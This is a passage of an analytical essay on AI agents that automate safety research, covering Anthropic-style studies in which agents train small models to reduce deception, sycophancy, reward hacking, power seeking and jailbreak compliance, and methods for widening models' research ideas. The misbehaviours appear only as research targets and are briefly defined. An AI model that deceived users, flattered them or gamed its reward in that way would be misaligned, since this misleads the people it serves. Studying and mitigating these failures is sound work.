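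A single agent can also get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at quite different scores, and that much more computing time didn't close the gap. Each run stayed in what the researchers call an idea basin, a small region of possible solutions. This differs from convergence because the runs didn't all reach equally good solutions. Two agents could both choose self-training and then get stuck on different versions of it.

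*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of narrowing. An agent that keeps a change only when its score improves tends to make small refinements to its current best method. The agent can use the score to rank the methods it has tried, but not to decide which direction to try next or when to give one up.

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that researchers may need diversity more than taste if results are the only test of a direction. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", selects training examples partly by how well the teacher's labels fit the student's own internal groupings. It reached 0.75, and an agent that only repeated its field's expectations would be unlikely to produce it. But the argument works only where trying an idea takes few resources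 and the score is trustworthy, and Anthropic says it chose this problem because it is unusually well suited to automation.

People also chose the problem, the data, the score and the two models, although Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". The choice of models affected which directions looked promising. The team picked small models partly to keep each training run under two hours. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on these models, although they might work on larger ones.

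### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second project, from August 2026, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, they could train the small model for about half an hour on one processor.

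Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. For three benchmarks with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43, so an agent gains a lot by improving its weakest result. If any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero. The best methods scored between 26 percent, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

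The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report 67 percent for the agents' best method and 10 percent for the best human idea.

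This comparison favours the agents in several ways. The human researchers submitted a proposal and never saw a score, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest score favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random error that had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Using the geometric mean also puts untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a method that neglects one benchmark gets zero and only the agents could see this and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact.

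Averages make the gap look even wider. Anthropic's summary of the study contrasts the agents' 85 percent on deception with the researchers' 20 percent. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic and the study both say that the comparison isn't direct, but take it as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

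### Does it help to start from a human idea?

Another experiment in the same study is more directly relevant to who should set the research direction. Each of thirty runs started from one of the human ideas and was told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and then abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Thirty other runs chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

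The researchers then looked at teams working on jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea that all five agents shared, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Teams with five ideas started with a broader mix of methods, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with one, but they lost that lead within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

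These results count against the view that people must supply direction, but only for the choice of method. People had already chosen the problem, and every human idea was a way of solving it. The agents without a human idea also had human help, because every team read a survey of earlier methods that other agents had compiled from the literature before each run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore say that the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help.

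The August result also seems to contradict the April one, where separate directions raised the score greatly. One likely reason is that the April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked worse than vague directions. In August, the agents also began each attempt by reading a leaderboard of all methods so far, which would draw them towards the winning family. One family of jailbreak remedies may also be better than the rest, in which case the teams were right to settle on it. The large benefit in April is less certain than the August finding because the April comparison used a single team of each kind, while the August one used many runs.

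The August study also gives less reason to think that narrowing is harmful. Averaged over the ten failures, the spread of methods declined slightly during a run while scores kept rising. About 80 percent of the final score came in the first quarter of the run, which the researchers call the exploratory phase. But early gains are easier in almost any search, so the timing is weak evidence that variety produced them.

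### One method for each failure

The agents' choice of methods is the best evidence in either report that an agenda can follow the literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

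They may be right, but the literature could have reached the agents through the survey as well as through training. An experimenter could easily separate the two routes by running the agents with no survey and no web access, then counting the methods again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the agents on sycophancy under those conditions, and the score was 20.7 percent, compared with 29.4 percent with a survey but no web access. Repeated runs under one condition differed by more than that, so the scores are weak evidence of the survey's value. Counting the families of methods in those two runs would be more informative.

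The experiment's rules also encouraged these choices. Agents couldn't take training data from a stronger model, which made the small model's own answers an obvious source. The limit of half an hour on one processor left little time for reinforcement learning. An agent with no inherited preferences might therefore have made many of the same choices. The agents also changed methods on jailbreaks and one other failure, moving from imitating example answers to preference optimization once it scored better.

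Whether the agents amplified the literature or only reproduced it depends on how many published remedies for sycophancy train a model on its own answers. Either way, the human researchers weren't noticeably more original. Language-model judges, scoring novelty from 1 to 100, gave the human ideas 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and gave the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core mechanism. Agents can produce less conventional methods than they usually do. In two more runs, a judge rejected any proposal it found unsurprising, and the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, while their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. When another model tested them in simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

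### Problems that already have a benchmark

A team of agents could try every family of methods on one problem and still leave out the problems that matter most. Neither report tested for omitted problems, because the agents never chose which problem to work on.

People chose the ten failures, and their selection rules are a clear example of the streetlight effect. Each failure had to be widely studied and plausible in a model that the public uses. It also needed benchmarks with at least 25 usable test cases, on which the small model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 before training. These rules are sensible for an experiment, since nobody can demonstrate an improvement on a test that a model already passes, but they exclude rare failures. A model that misbehaves in one case out of 1,000 scores 0.999, well above the limit. On a benchmark with 200 examples, about the average in this study, it would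 have an 82 percent chance of never misbehaving.

The rules apply before any agent starts work, so even an agent that had learned from a perfectly balanced literature would have received the same ten problems. The missing problems are therefore not evidence of bias in training data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that these could become dangerous in more capable models. In later runs on larger models, the researchers replaced the benchmarks with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour in another, but people still had to name the kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

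Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list its staff wrote for other researchers, gives a rough idea of what the ten failures leave out. It includes detecting when a model is behaving strangely in ways nobody specified beforehand, and finding out whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It describes current measurements of alignment as focused on "relatively surface-level properties" and calls many of the deeper questions vague or ill-defined. Weak-to-strong supervision is also on the list, so the April project took up an acknowledged open problem, but one whose results can be scored. The list is a weak standard for comparison because it comes from the same company and doesn't claim to be complete.

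Cheap agents could make the imbalance worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid the human researchers, so work on problems with benchmarks could multiply while other work stays expensive. Wen and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that if agents take over the well-specified problems, people will have more time for the vague and risky ones. The outcome depends on how researchers use the time they save. If they spend it checking agents' results on benchmarks, they will have no more time for anything else.

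The imbalance could also reach future models through their training. Wen and colleagues suggest training new agents on the complete logs of earlier ones. These logs would include failed attempts, which might help with the shortage of null results. But they would also contain thousands of attempts on problems with benchmarks and none on the rest, so the training data would emphasize problems that people chose for convenience.

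### Is it wrong to search where the light is?

Published AI safety research already clusters in a few subfields, and some alignment researchers think the field was avoiding its hardest problems well before AI agents joined it. John Wentworth made this case in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped that the field would settle on a shared understanding of its central problem and then progress much faster, but he now called that hope "basically dead". He argued that researchers turn from the hard parts of alignment to problems on which they can make visible progress, and that this progress then attracts more people.

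Funding can reinforce this without anyone intending it. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* notes that if good work has no visible results for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support. Arb Research tried to include early, hard-to-describe work in its 2025 review of alignment research, but concluded that it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A model that learned about alignment from such reviews would learn little about the early, hard-to-describe kind. If Wentworth is right, an agent that reproduced the field's agenda would also reproduce its most serious mistake.

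One reply is that people can find out they are wrong when they work on measurable problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite the warning by Bowkis and colleagues about tasks that are hard to supervise, and point out that their own study tests fixes with a benchmark rather than a person's judgment. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argues that progress in deep learning has come almost entirely from experiments, often crude ones, and hardly at all from sophisticated theory, and predicts that progress in alignment will come the same way. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments that advanced deep learning had measures of success, and Wentworth's complaint is about problems that have none.

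Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision, a measurable problem, partly because a general solution might help train agents to judge research that has no clear score. The poor results outside the original task suggest that a general solution is still some way off.

Unlike the drunk in the streetlight joke, researchers usually don't know where the keys were lost. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the keys are under the light and a 70 percent chance that they are in the dark park. If the keys are in the place searched, an hour's search would find them 90 percent of the time under the light and 5 percent of the time in the park. The first hour therefore has a 27 percent chance of success under the light, compared with 3.5 percent in the park. If an hour under the light fails, a second hour there has only a 3.7 percent chance, while an hour in the park now has a 4.8 percent chance.

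On these numbers, researchers should start with problems that are easy to measure and later move on to those that are hard to measure. Agents work through the easy-to-measure problems much faster, so researchers should move on sooner. The comparison also changes if somebody can make the other problems easier to measure, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing ideas as the main bottleneck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest software that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a benchmark, so that agents could start work on it soon. People would still have to notice the failure first or, as the three also propose, train a model to predict it.

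## Experiments that try to widen what models propose

In Anthropic's April project, agents kept using a wider range of methods when people gave each one a different starting direction. Several teams have sought similar variety with less human help. They have reworded the request, given each session a character to play, coordinated the suggestions that many researchers receive, and searched for combinations of ideas that researchers seldom try. Most of these methods made the ideas more varied, but only some teams tested their methods on research. More varied ideas can also still miss a topic that the model's sources leave out.

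### Rewording the request

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training favours familiar answers, and propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. VentureBeat quotes a one-sentence version: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." Asking for a range of jokes typically produces some unfamiliar ones, whereas the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a familiar joke. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as from a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

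Much of this gain may come simply from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain prompt that asks for all answers at once and doesn't mention probabilities. On a set of simple questions, lists of up to 100 answers from GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent coverage with the plain prompt and 77.6 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent.

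Even a perfect version of the method would only undo the effects of post-training. The model would reproduce the skew in its training text instead of amplifying it. A topic whose share had fallen from 10 to 2 percent would return to 10 percent, but a topic missing from the training text would still be missing.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* tested two other changes on stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects. One was an instruction to make the answer "stand out from other responses that might be generated for this same task". The other was a planning step, in which the model names five broad directions and then writes 30 of its 150 ideas in each. The instruction alone raised the average distance between ideas by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and used about 10 percent more tokens. The two together raised it by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet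 4.6 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the first seven or eight ideas produced this way were spread as evenly over the possible kinds of idea as all 150 from an ordinary prompt.

For GPT-5.4, the combination used 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt. Showing the model earlier ideas and asking it to differ from them achieved almost the same variety but used 3.7 times as many. Automatic measures of quality stayed level or improved. The planning step probably works for the same reason as assigned topics did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, since different requests contain different instructions. But here the model chooses the directions, so the 150 ideas will include none that fall outside its five. And if the planning step gives everyone who uses it the same five directions, their ideas will still be alike.

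*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on 81 design problems, such as an irrigation system or a way to promote diversity at a university. Most of the prompts walked a model through an established creativity method. Others told it to sort its first ideas into categories and then look outside them, or to go beyond obvious answers. Every prompt based on a creativity method produced more novel ideas than the two plain prompts, but some of the short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas did better than the elaborate methods.

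The five models, each from a different company, still gave similar answers that heavily emphasized digital technology. Ideas can become both more novel and more alike because Carichon and colleagues measured novelty as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produce. If the word "wild" shifts every model's output toward the same new ideas, all of those ideas count as novel. Surprising adjectives in the design problem had a similar effect, making ideas more novel but less varied.

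Changing the model itself has done little more to reduce similarity between models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to encourage more varied answers. In a word-association task, ordinary models took 25.5 percent of their words from their ten most frequent ones, and the adjustment lowered this share by 10.2 percentage points. But similarity between different models fell by only 3.3 percent on a task with sentence-length answers and 6.3 percent on one with longer answers.

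### Giving each session a character

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Yuting Deng, Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia distinguish two reasons why a model's ideas lack variety. The first is that separate sessions draw on the same knowledge, whereas each person knows only a small and unusual part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher, for example, might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes. The second is fixation, in which early ideas limit later ones, as also happens in people.

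The researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, which gives 810 possible combinations. In two further conditions, GPT-4o played a character in each session. The characters were either well-known fitness entrepreneurs or ordinary people picked at random from a public set of invented ones, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

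| Source of ideas | Combinations covered | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no character | 89 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o as entrepreneurs | 164 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 208 | 0.88 |

With ordinary characters, the model produced as many combinations as the people did. The entrepreneurs probably did less well because texts often mention them together, so their names lead a model to similar ideas. But each ordinary character also narrowed its own session, as the last column shows.

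To reduce fixation, the researchers had the model write ten short titles in each session, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas. With this procedure and ordinary characters, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. Part of the gain may come from writing all ten ideas at once, because the improvement over characters alone was smaller when the model wrote them one at a time. The same procedure didn't help people, who covered 184 combinations with it.

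The problem seems to be getting worse. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Deng, Brucks and Toubia suggest that training for reliability may concentrate newer models on the same starting points. Their remedies still worked on the newer model and ranked in the same order of effectiveness, though ordinary characters had less of an advantage over entrepreneurs. The study used ideas for fitness products, which are very different from research questions, and didn't test whether the more varied ideas were better.

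### Coordinating suggestions across researchers

A model could be given a real researcher's career instead of an invented character. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called DivAlign that does this, and tests it on the records of 95 AI researchers in five subfields. A model first uses a biography and up to 15 papers to write a profile of how the researcher's work has developed, what they have built, and which open problems their papers identify. It then proposes five research directions for that researcher.

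Next, the model scores each direction from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they could judge the relevant literature critically, and how much they would learn. The average of the three is the fit, *A*. The system then chooses one direction *d* for each researcher *r*, starting with the pair that has the highest value of

$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

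Here *S* is the set of directions it has already chosen for anyone, "sim" is cosine similarity, and λ is 0.2. A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to one already chosen scores 0.66, which is lower than the 0.69 for a direction with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.4.

With a simple request based on a biography and paper titles, the average similarity between a researcher's suggestion and the closest suggestion made to any other researcher was 0.704. Using a detailed profile, still with one suggestion per researcher, did not lower it (0.706). Choosing the best-fitting of five suggestions lowered it to 0.663, and adding a penalty for similarity lowered it to 0.608. A stronger model produced slightly more similar suggestions, at 0.689 without the penalty and 0.620 with it.

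The average fit hardly changed when Xu and colleagues added the penalty, from 0.774 to 0.773. This is limited evidence that the penalty preserves fit, because the scores barely separate one suggestion from another. When a second model rescored the five suggestions, it picked the same best one for only 30.5 percent of researchers, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Sixteen experienced AI researchers also compared sets of five suggestions without knowing their source. On breadth, distinctness and quality, they chose DivAlign's sets more often than those produced by the simple request, but they didn't assess whether a suggestion suited its recipient.

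The penalty requires somebody to see everyone's suggestions. A laboratory could arrange that for its staff, but researchers who consult a chatbot separately have nobody to do this. The system also keeps each person near their existing work and is instructed to propose directions that suit a leading conference. It can spread 95 researchers more evenly across the topics they are able to work on, but if none of them works near a neglected problem, it probably won't suggest that problem to anyone.

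### Combinations that researchers are unlikely to try

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the existing literature. They collected 16,068 papers on language models from conferences between 2017 and 2025. A model summarised each paper's methods and split the summary into short statements of a technique and its purpose. One such statement is that a single artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network hard to interpret. The researchers grouped statements with similar meanings across papers into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains 3.38 atoms.

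They trained one small model to judge coherence, meaning whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong in one paper. It learns to predict a paper's next atom from the others, much as a language model predicts words. The coherence of a set *S* is the average log-probability of its atoms:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t=1}^{|S|} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

A second model estimates availability, meaning whether existing researchers are in a position to think of the combination. For each author, the team listed every atom in the author's papers and split the list at random into two parts. The model learned to match parts that came from the same author, and so learned which atoms tend to go together in a career. To score a new combination, it measures the combination's similarity to each of 39,791 authors and takes the median of the closest few. One versatile author therefore can't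 make a combination count as available if nobody else comes close.

Unavailability, *U*, is the negative of availability. The researchers expressed both scores as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average of all candidates, and combined them:

$$F(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S)$$

They set β to 0.7. A combination that is two standard deviations above average in coherence and average in unavailability scores 0.6, while one that is 1 above in coherence and 1.5 above in unavailability scores 1.35. The system scores all 3,353,896 combinations of three atoms and keeps the top 300 before a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, turns each one into a short proposal.

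For comparison, Claude and Gemini received the full list of atoms and chose 300 novel but feasible sets of three, either one per request or all in one long request. Another 300 sets were chosen at random. Claude wrote all the proposals, so the sources differed only in the atoms they chose. The table gives the effective number of distinct ideas in each group of 300 proposals and two measures of quality.

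| Source of combinations | Distinct ideas | Human rating | Rank of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien sampling | 225.2 | 4.03 | 0.633 |
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 4.03 | 0.574 |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 3.68 | 0.495 |
| Claude, one request | 197.9 | – | – |
| Gemini, one request | 182.7 | – | – |
| Random choice | 250.4 | 3.75 | 0.295 |

Claude's ideas became much more varied when its context included its earlier choices. That change alone closed 84 percent of the gap between separate requests to Claude and the new method. A laboratory that can't build two scoring models could therefore get most of the variety by asking for a long list, although this becomes harder as the list of atoms grows. Artiles and colleagues estimate that covering all of AI research would take about 30,000 atoms.

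### How good were the unlikely ideas?

For the human ratings, ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea from each source. With only ten ideas per source, the ratings support the claim that the new ideas weren't noticeably worse than Claude's. But random combinations also came close, which suggests either that ratings of short proposals are a weak test or that Claude can make almost any three atoms sound reasonable.

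An automated system then ran experiments on the same 40 ideas and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 compared. The last column of the table gives the average rank, where 1 is best. Random combinations now did clearly worse, and two of the ten never led to a finished report. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, 50 people with relevant qualifications compared ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual people 68 percent of the time, while the people agreed with one another 58 percent of the time.

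GPT-5.5 also compared 50 proposals from each source. The new method won 55.6 percent of its comparisons and Gemini won 54.4 percent. The instructions favoured the new method because they told GPT-5.5 to pick the idea that was plausible but less likely to occur to the research community. Two of the study's authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

Two of Claude's ten ideas focused on interpretability, but eight of the ten reports that followed did, so the work returned to a popular subject during the automated experiments. None of the new method's ideas or reports focused on interpretability. Checking the breadth of proposals is therefore not enough, because an agenda can narrow again while agents carry it out.

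The strongest test used only papers from before 2025 to predict combinations in 2025 papers. The researchers ranked 1,143,135 sets of three atoms and compared the top 10,000 with the 2,424 sets that appeared that year. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of them, 35.9 times as many as chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that their atoms had not appeared together in an earlier paper, compared with 12.3 expected by chance. With β at 0.4, the ranking found fewer sets, 453, but 40 were new, so some weight on unavailability helped to find new combinations. The number of new sets fell to 16 at a β of 0.6, and at 0.9 the ranking found none of the 2025 sets.

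This supports the coherence score well, but not the other half of the method. Like Zhong and colleagues' matching score, the test gives no credit for a good idea that researchers overlook. Artiles and colleagues say the best test would be to wait and see whether such ideas become productive, which will take years.

### Variety is different from coverage

Variety is how much ideas differ from one another, and coverage is how many questions on an independent list they address. Random choice produced the most variety in the table, so variety is easy to get. Coverage is harder because it depends on the options available to choose from.

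Every idea from alien sampling is a set of three atoms from a vocabulary of 273. A question that depends on a concept outside that vocabulary is in none of the 3.35 million possible sets, and changing β cannot add it. Adding one concept would create 37,128 new sets. The vocabulary also omits some published ideas, because an atom has to recur across papers. The atoms describe methods, so a question about whom a system harms may have no atom of its own, even if a paper raises it.

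Adding a concept from outside, such as a complaint from people who live near a data centre, would not be enough. The coherence model was trained on published papers, so it would have no examples of the concept in use and couldn't distinguish a sensible combination from a foolish one. In this method, "coherent" means similar to what researchers have already combined. This limit is stricter than the one on human researchers, who also combine known ideas but can go and look at something nobody has written about.

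The limit applies only to the ingredients, so a new combination of them can still be a question that nobody has asked. Many good questions may be of this kind.

Having a model play characters has a similar limit. When GPT-4o played ordinary people and revised its titles, it covered 22 percent more combinations than people did, but it reached only 27 of the 28 categories, while people reached all of them. A model can also play a resident of Avalon, the community near the coke works, but its output depends on what it learned about such residents. If nobody has written down their worries, the character will probably have the worries that people usually write about.

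Using several models helps with some omissions. Suppose each of five models has an 80 percent chance of missing a topic in 100 proposals. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 33 percent. If they miss it because it is absent from text they all share, then whenever one model misses it, all five do, and the chance stays at 80 percent. Bisht and colleagues found that ten models provided only slightly more distinct ideas than one, which is closer to the second case.

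In separate requests, Claude and Gemini chose sets of three atoms, and about 5 percent of all the different sets were chosen by both. Two random groups of 300 sets would almost never share even one. Both models concentrated on interpretability, although the list they received contained each atom once and in a new order every time. The preference must therefore come from the models. Comparing it with interpretability's share of the 16,068 papers would show whether the models favor the topic more than the literature does.

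Still, about 95 percent of the sets were not shared, so a second model added many combinations. It added less to the range of ingredients. Claude used 85 atoms and Gemini 118, so at least 70 of the 273 appeared in neither model's ideas. A second model should help most when its training text differs from the first model's, for example by including another language's journals or an archive of failed experiments.

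### Checks from outside the model

A medical laboratory could compare a model's proposals with a standard, such as a ranking of diseases by harm. Specialists would then review the largest gaps and separate the open questions from those that are settled or hopeless.

Neither Artiles and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues made such a comparison. They judged ideas by their similarity to other ideas, by ratings and by later papers. Others may have tested a comparison standard on a model's research agenda, but this still needs checking. Zhong and colleagues' results with assigned topics suggest that a laboratory could get proposals on a neglected disease by asking for them. Their quality is less certain, since a model may have learned little about a disease that few papers discuss.

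The main cost is the specialists' time. If a comparison produces 200 gaps and a specialist needs two hours to judge each one, the judging costs $60,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's study paid human researchers. If one gap in 20 is a good open question, each of the ten costs $6,000 to find. That is much more than the cost of generating another thousand proposals, but much less than the cost of a year of research on the wrong problem.

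A research team can also check a model's list of questions by asking the people a problem affects for their own. The team should collect their questions before showing them the model's, which they might otherwise repeat. Deng, Brucks and Toubia cite an experiment in which people borrowed from examples without realising it, even after being told not to. The team should then ask the same people to rank both lists together, without saying which questions came from the model.

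This check can find a question that has never been in print, which recombining papers can't be relied on to do. But someone then has to turn a resident's complaint about a smell into a question that measurements could answer, and measuring the air near a coke works may take months. The team that asks should be ready to pay for such work, or it will have taken up the residents' time for nothing. Using residents' questions to audit a model's agenda is only a proposal here, and any existing trials of it would be worth finding.

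A laboratory could also reserve part of its effort for questions that have no dataset or benchmark. This addresses the streetlight effect directly, but it can reduce the number of successful projects. Suppose a laboratory reserves 20 of its 100 projects for such questions, and 5 percent of these succeed compared with 30 percent of ordinary projects. It gives up six expected successes and gains one, so the reserve is worthwhile only if that one success is worth more than six ordinary ones. It might be, if the success opens a problem that nobody could work on before, but a laboratory can't assume this about every neglected question.

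Reserved projects also need people who can do them. In a small trial with 24 researchers, Xu and colleagues scored whether each suggested direction could be carried out by the researcher it was meant for and by the others. The average score was 0.865 for the intended researchers and 0.605 for the others. Researchers moved to a neglected problem will often need training or new colleagues, and their progress is harder to judge because the problem has no benchmark. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Artiles and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this kind of reserve.

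Many research directions are neglected for good reason. Artiles and colleagues propose that a system check each idea's computing needs, the available data and any known proofs that the problem is hard, so that it drops impossible ideas before spending money on them. They also point out that their method can't distinguish a combination that researchers overlooked from one that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons. In virology, for example, a search for coherent ideas that nobody pursues could turn up experiments that scientists have agreed not to do. Artiles and colleagues therefore restrict the method to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and recommend screening the results. For a single idea, the simplest precaution is to ask a specialist why nobody is working on it.
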